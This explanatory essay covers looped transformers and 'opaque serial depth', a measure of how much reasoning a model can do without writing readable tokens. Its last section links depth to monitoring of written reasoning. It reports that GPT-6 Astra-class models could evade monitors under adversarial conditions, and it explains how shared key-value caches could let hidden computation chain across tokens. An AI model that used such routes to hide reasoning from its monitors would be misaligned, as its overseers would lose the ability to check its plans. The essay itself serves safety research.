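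A looped or recurrent-depth model applies the same layers several times before it produces each token, which adds depth without adding parameters. Huginn-0125, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers at the start, four repeated layers in the middle, and two layers at the end. The number of repetitions varied randomly during training and averaged 32. With 32 repetitions, the model applies 132 layers in sequence but stores only eight.

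Looped models allow a cleaner test of depth than ordinary ones, because researchers can change the number of passes while keeping the weights the same. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) did this on several reasoning tasks. On a plot of accuracy by number of passes and task complexity, the boundary between success and failure was diagonal, with more complex tasks needing more passes. A depth threshold that rises with the length of a task would produce this pattern. This is consistent with the *SanSi* experiments, in which a small model that looped its layers followed more steps than Qwen3.5-4B.

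Other results are less favourable. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, examined Sona, their own looped model with 543 million parameters. After 16 ordinary layers, Sona runs one block of layers four times and then a second block four times. In September 2026, they reported that stopping after the first of these eight applications raised the loss on maths text by 1.43. It would be natural to credit the whole difference to depth, but two intermediate tests suggest otherwise:

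| What the model runs | Block applications | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First block once | 1 | 2.643 |
| First block eight times, always as if it were the first iteration | 8 | 1.960 |
| First block's four iterations, then the fourth repeated | 8 | 1.999 |
| Both blocks as trained | 8 | 1.217 |

Dau and colleagues attribute 48 percent of the gap to the number of applications, 55 percent to the second block, and −3 percent to "distinct depth", the benefit of running four different iterations instead of repeating one. They conclude that most of the apparent gain did not come from depth.

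That conclusion depends on their definition of depth. If depth is the number of layers applied one after another, running a block eight times instead of once adds depth, and it lowered the loss by 0.68. Some of this improvement may have a simpler cause, because Sona's output step had only received vectors that had been through all eight applications. Correcting the predictions' confidence closed 26 percent of the total gap. The second block's contribution is easier to interpret because it lowered the loss by 0.78 without any additional applications. About half of the gap therefore came from using different weights, not from greater depth under either definition.

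The result may also be specific to Sona, which was undertrained and always ran eight applications in training. In the same study, Huginn's loss fell by 1.83 between one repetition and 32, so the typical probability of the correct token rose about sixfold. Correcting the model's confidence explained none of this gain. But nearly all of the gain came in the first 16 repetitions, or 68 layers, even though Huginn trained with an average of 32 repetitions. Dau and colleagues accept that a well-trained looped model can benefit from its depth. Still, a looped model can apply far more layers than it benefits from, much as an ordinary model's layer count can exceed its effective depth.

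Looping has since reached commercial models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports from early September that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that repeating layers adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, so a larger model without loops could have the same effect. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

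### Opaque serial depth

For looped models, it isn't clear what "number of layers" should mean. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed a measure that avoids this question. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token.

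To calculate a model's depth, researchers break the model down into operations on at most two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Multiplying four pairs of numbers and adding up the results has depth 3, one for the multiplications and two for the additions, since the model can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers has depth log2(n), rounded up. Strictly, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so published figures are upper bounds.

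The table gives their figures for Google's Gemma 3 models at the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most | Depth per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

Serial depth hardly depends on text length. For the smallest model, it is 4,370 + 8 × log2(T), where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 8. Filler tokens add serial depth only because attention has to sum over more positions, which takes slightly longer.

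Opaque serial depth varies much more with architecture than with model size. If a model repeats its whole forward pass four times before each token, its opaque serial depth is four times as high. If a model feeds its final vector back in instead of writing a token, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' models do, 1,000 such steps make its opaque serial depth 1,000 times that of a single pass. If a model can store unreadable vectors in a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, its opaque serial depth has no fixed limit.

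Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more specific version in September 2026. It counts a token as readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating human text or other media, and if its developer hasn't since turned it into a code for something else. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4 × log2(width) + log2(text length) + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has a width of 1,152 and accepts 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Redwood's detailed count is 1,954. This is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model, because Redwood allows more to happen in a single operation. Figures from the two methods therefore can't be compared with each other.

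By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has also grown slowly in open models, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that number grows as the square root of training compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and takes more than three years to double.

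The depth count can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers performs two long series of normalisation steps, which together add 12,200 to the count. These steps process only 16 numbers at a time and use no learned parameters, so they can't do any reasoning. Redwood regards counting them as a flaw in its definition of depth.

### Whether depth predicts abilities

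For ordinary transformers, opaque serial depth predicts little that layer count doesn't. Depth per layer varies by less than 10 percent across the four Gemma models, and Redwood also finds a strong correlation between the two measures in open models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models have lower depth than others, based on an example with a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same automatic method. But layer count accounts for much of the difference, since their example has 28 layers and Gemma has 48. They also calculated the example's depth for a text of only 512 tokens.

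Neither measure predicts how capable a model is overall. By Redwood's formula, GPT-3 has a depth of about 8,100, while the far more capable gpt-oss-120b has a depth of only about 3,000. But if gpt-oss-120b writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, its computation can run through up to 360,000 layers in sequence, compared with 96 for an immediate answer from GPT-3. Since models began to reason in writing, the length and quality of that reasoning have been a better guide to their abilities than their layer count.

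The evidence that depth predicts what models can do without writing out their reasoning is weak so far. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, accuracy on Greenblatt's two-hop questions rose about sixfold. At Redwood's growth rate, depth would have increased by a factor of only 1.7 over that period. The true increase could be larger, since Google and OpenAI don't publish their models' layer counts, but better training is a more likely explanation for most of the gain. The 32-layer Llama model's poor results and the small planning model's failure to improve with extra layers also count against depth as a predictor.

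Opaque serial depth is more useful as an upper limit, and for comparing ordinary models with looped ones. Huginn stores only eight layers, fewer than the smallest GPT-3 model, but because it repeats layers, it ranks among the deepest models by the number of operations it performs in sequence. But Huginn gains almost nothing from the second half of its repetitions, so a model's depth is a better guide to what it might learn to do than to what it actually does.

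### How much reasoning stays readable

AI companies monitor written reasoning for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Depth matters because a model must use written reasoning for any plan that takes more steps than it can fit into one pass. Xu and colleagues think their results support monitoring, since even GPT-5.4 could plan only seven steps without writing. This limit is less secure than a true depth threshold would be, because it comes largely from training, and a different training method can raise it without changing the architecture.

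A model with low opaque serial depth can still write dishonest or unclear text. Redwood's measure counts written reasoning as readable even if training has made it garbled. Redwood chose this rule so that a company can calculate the depth before training a model, and it recommends separately testing how well people can monitor the trained model.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is much better at getting things done without written reasoning. Redwood considers it plausible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models and that this contributed, but says the cause is unclear. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers instructed them to. OpenAI found no evidence that they hid complex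 reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

Limiting the number of loops per token may not keep hidden reasoning short. Transformers save the keys and values from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only what the same layer saved, so information never moves from a later layer to an earlier one. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that some looped designs share these saved values between loops. If the first loop at a new token can read what the fourth loop saved at the previous token, it can continue the hidden computation from where the previous token's computation stopped. A 1,000-token answer could then contain a chain of up to 4,000 loops, although no token uses more than four. OpenAI has not said how Astra saves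 these values, or whether its comparison with GPT-4 refers to a single token or a whole answer.
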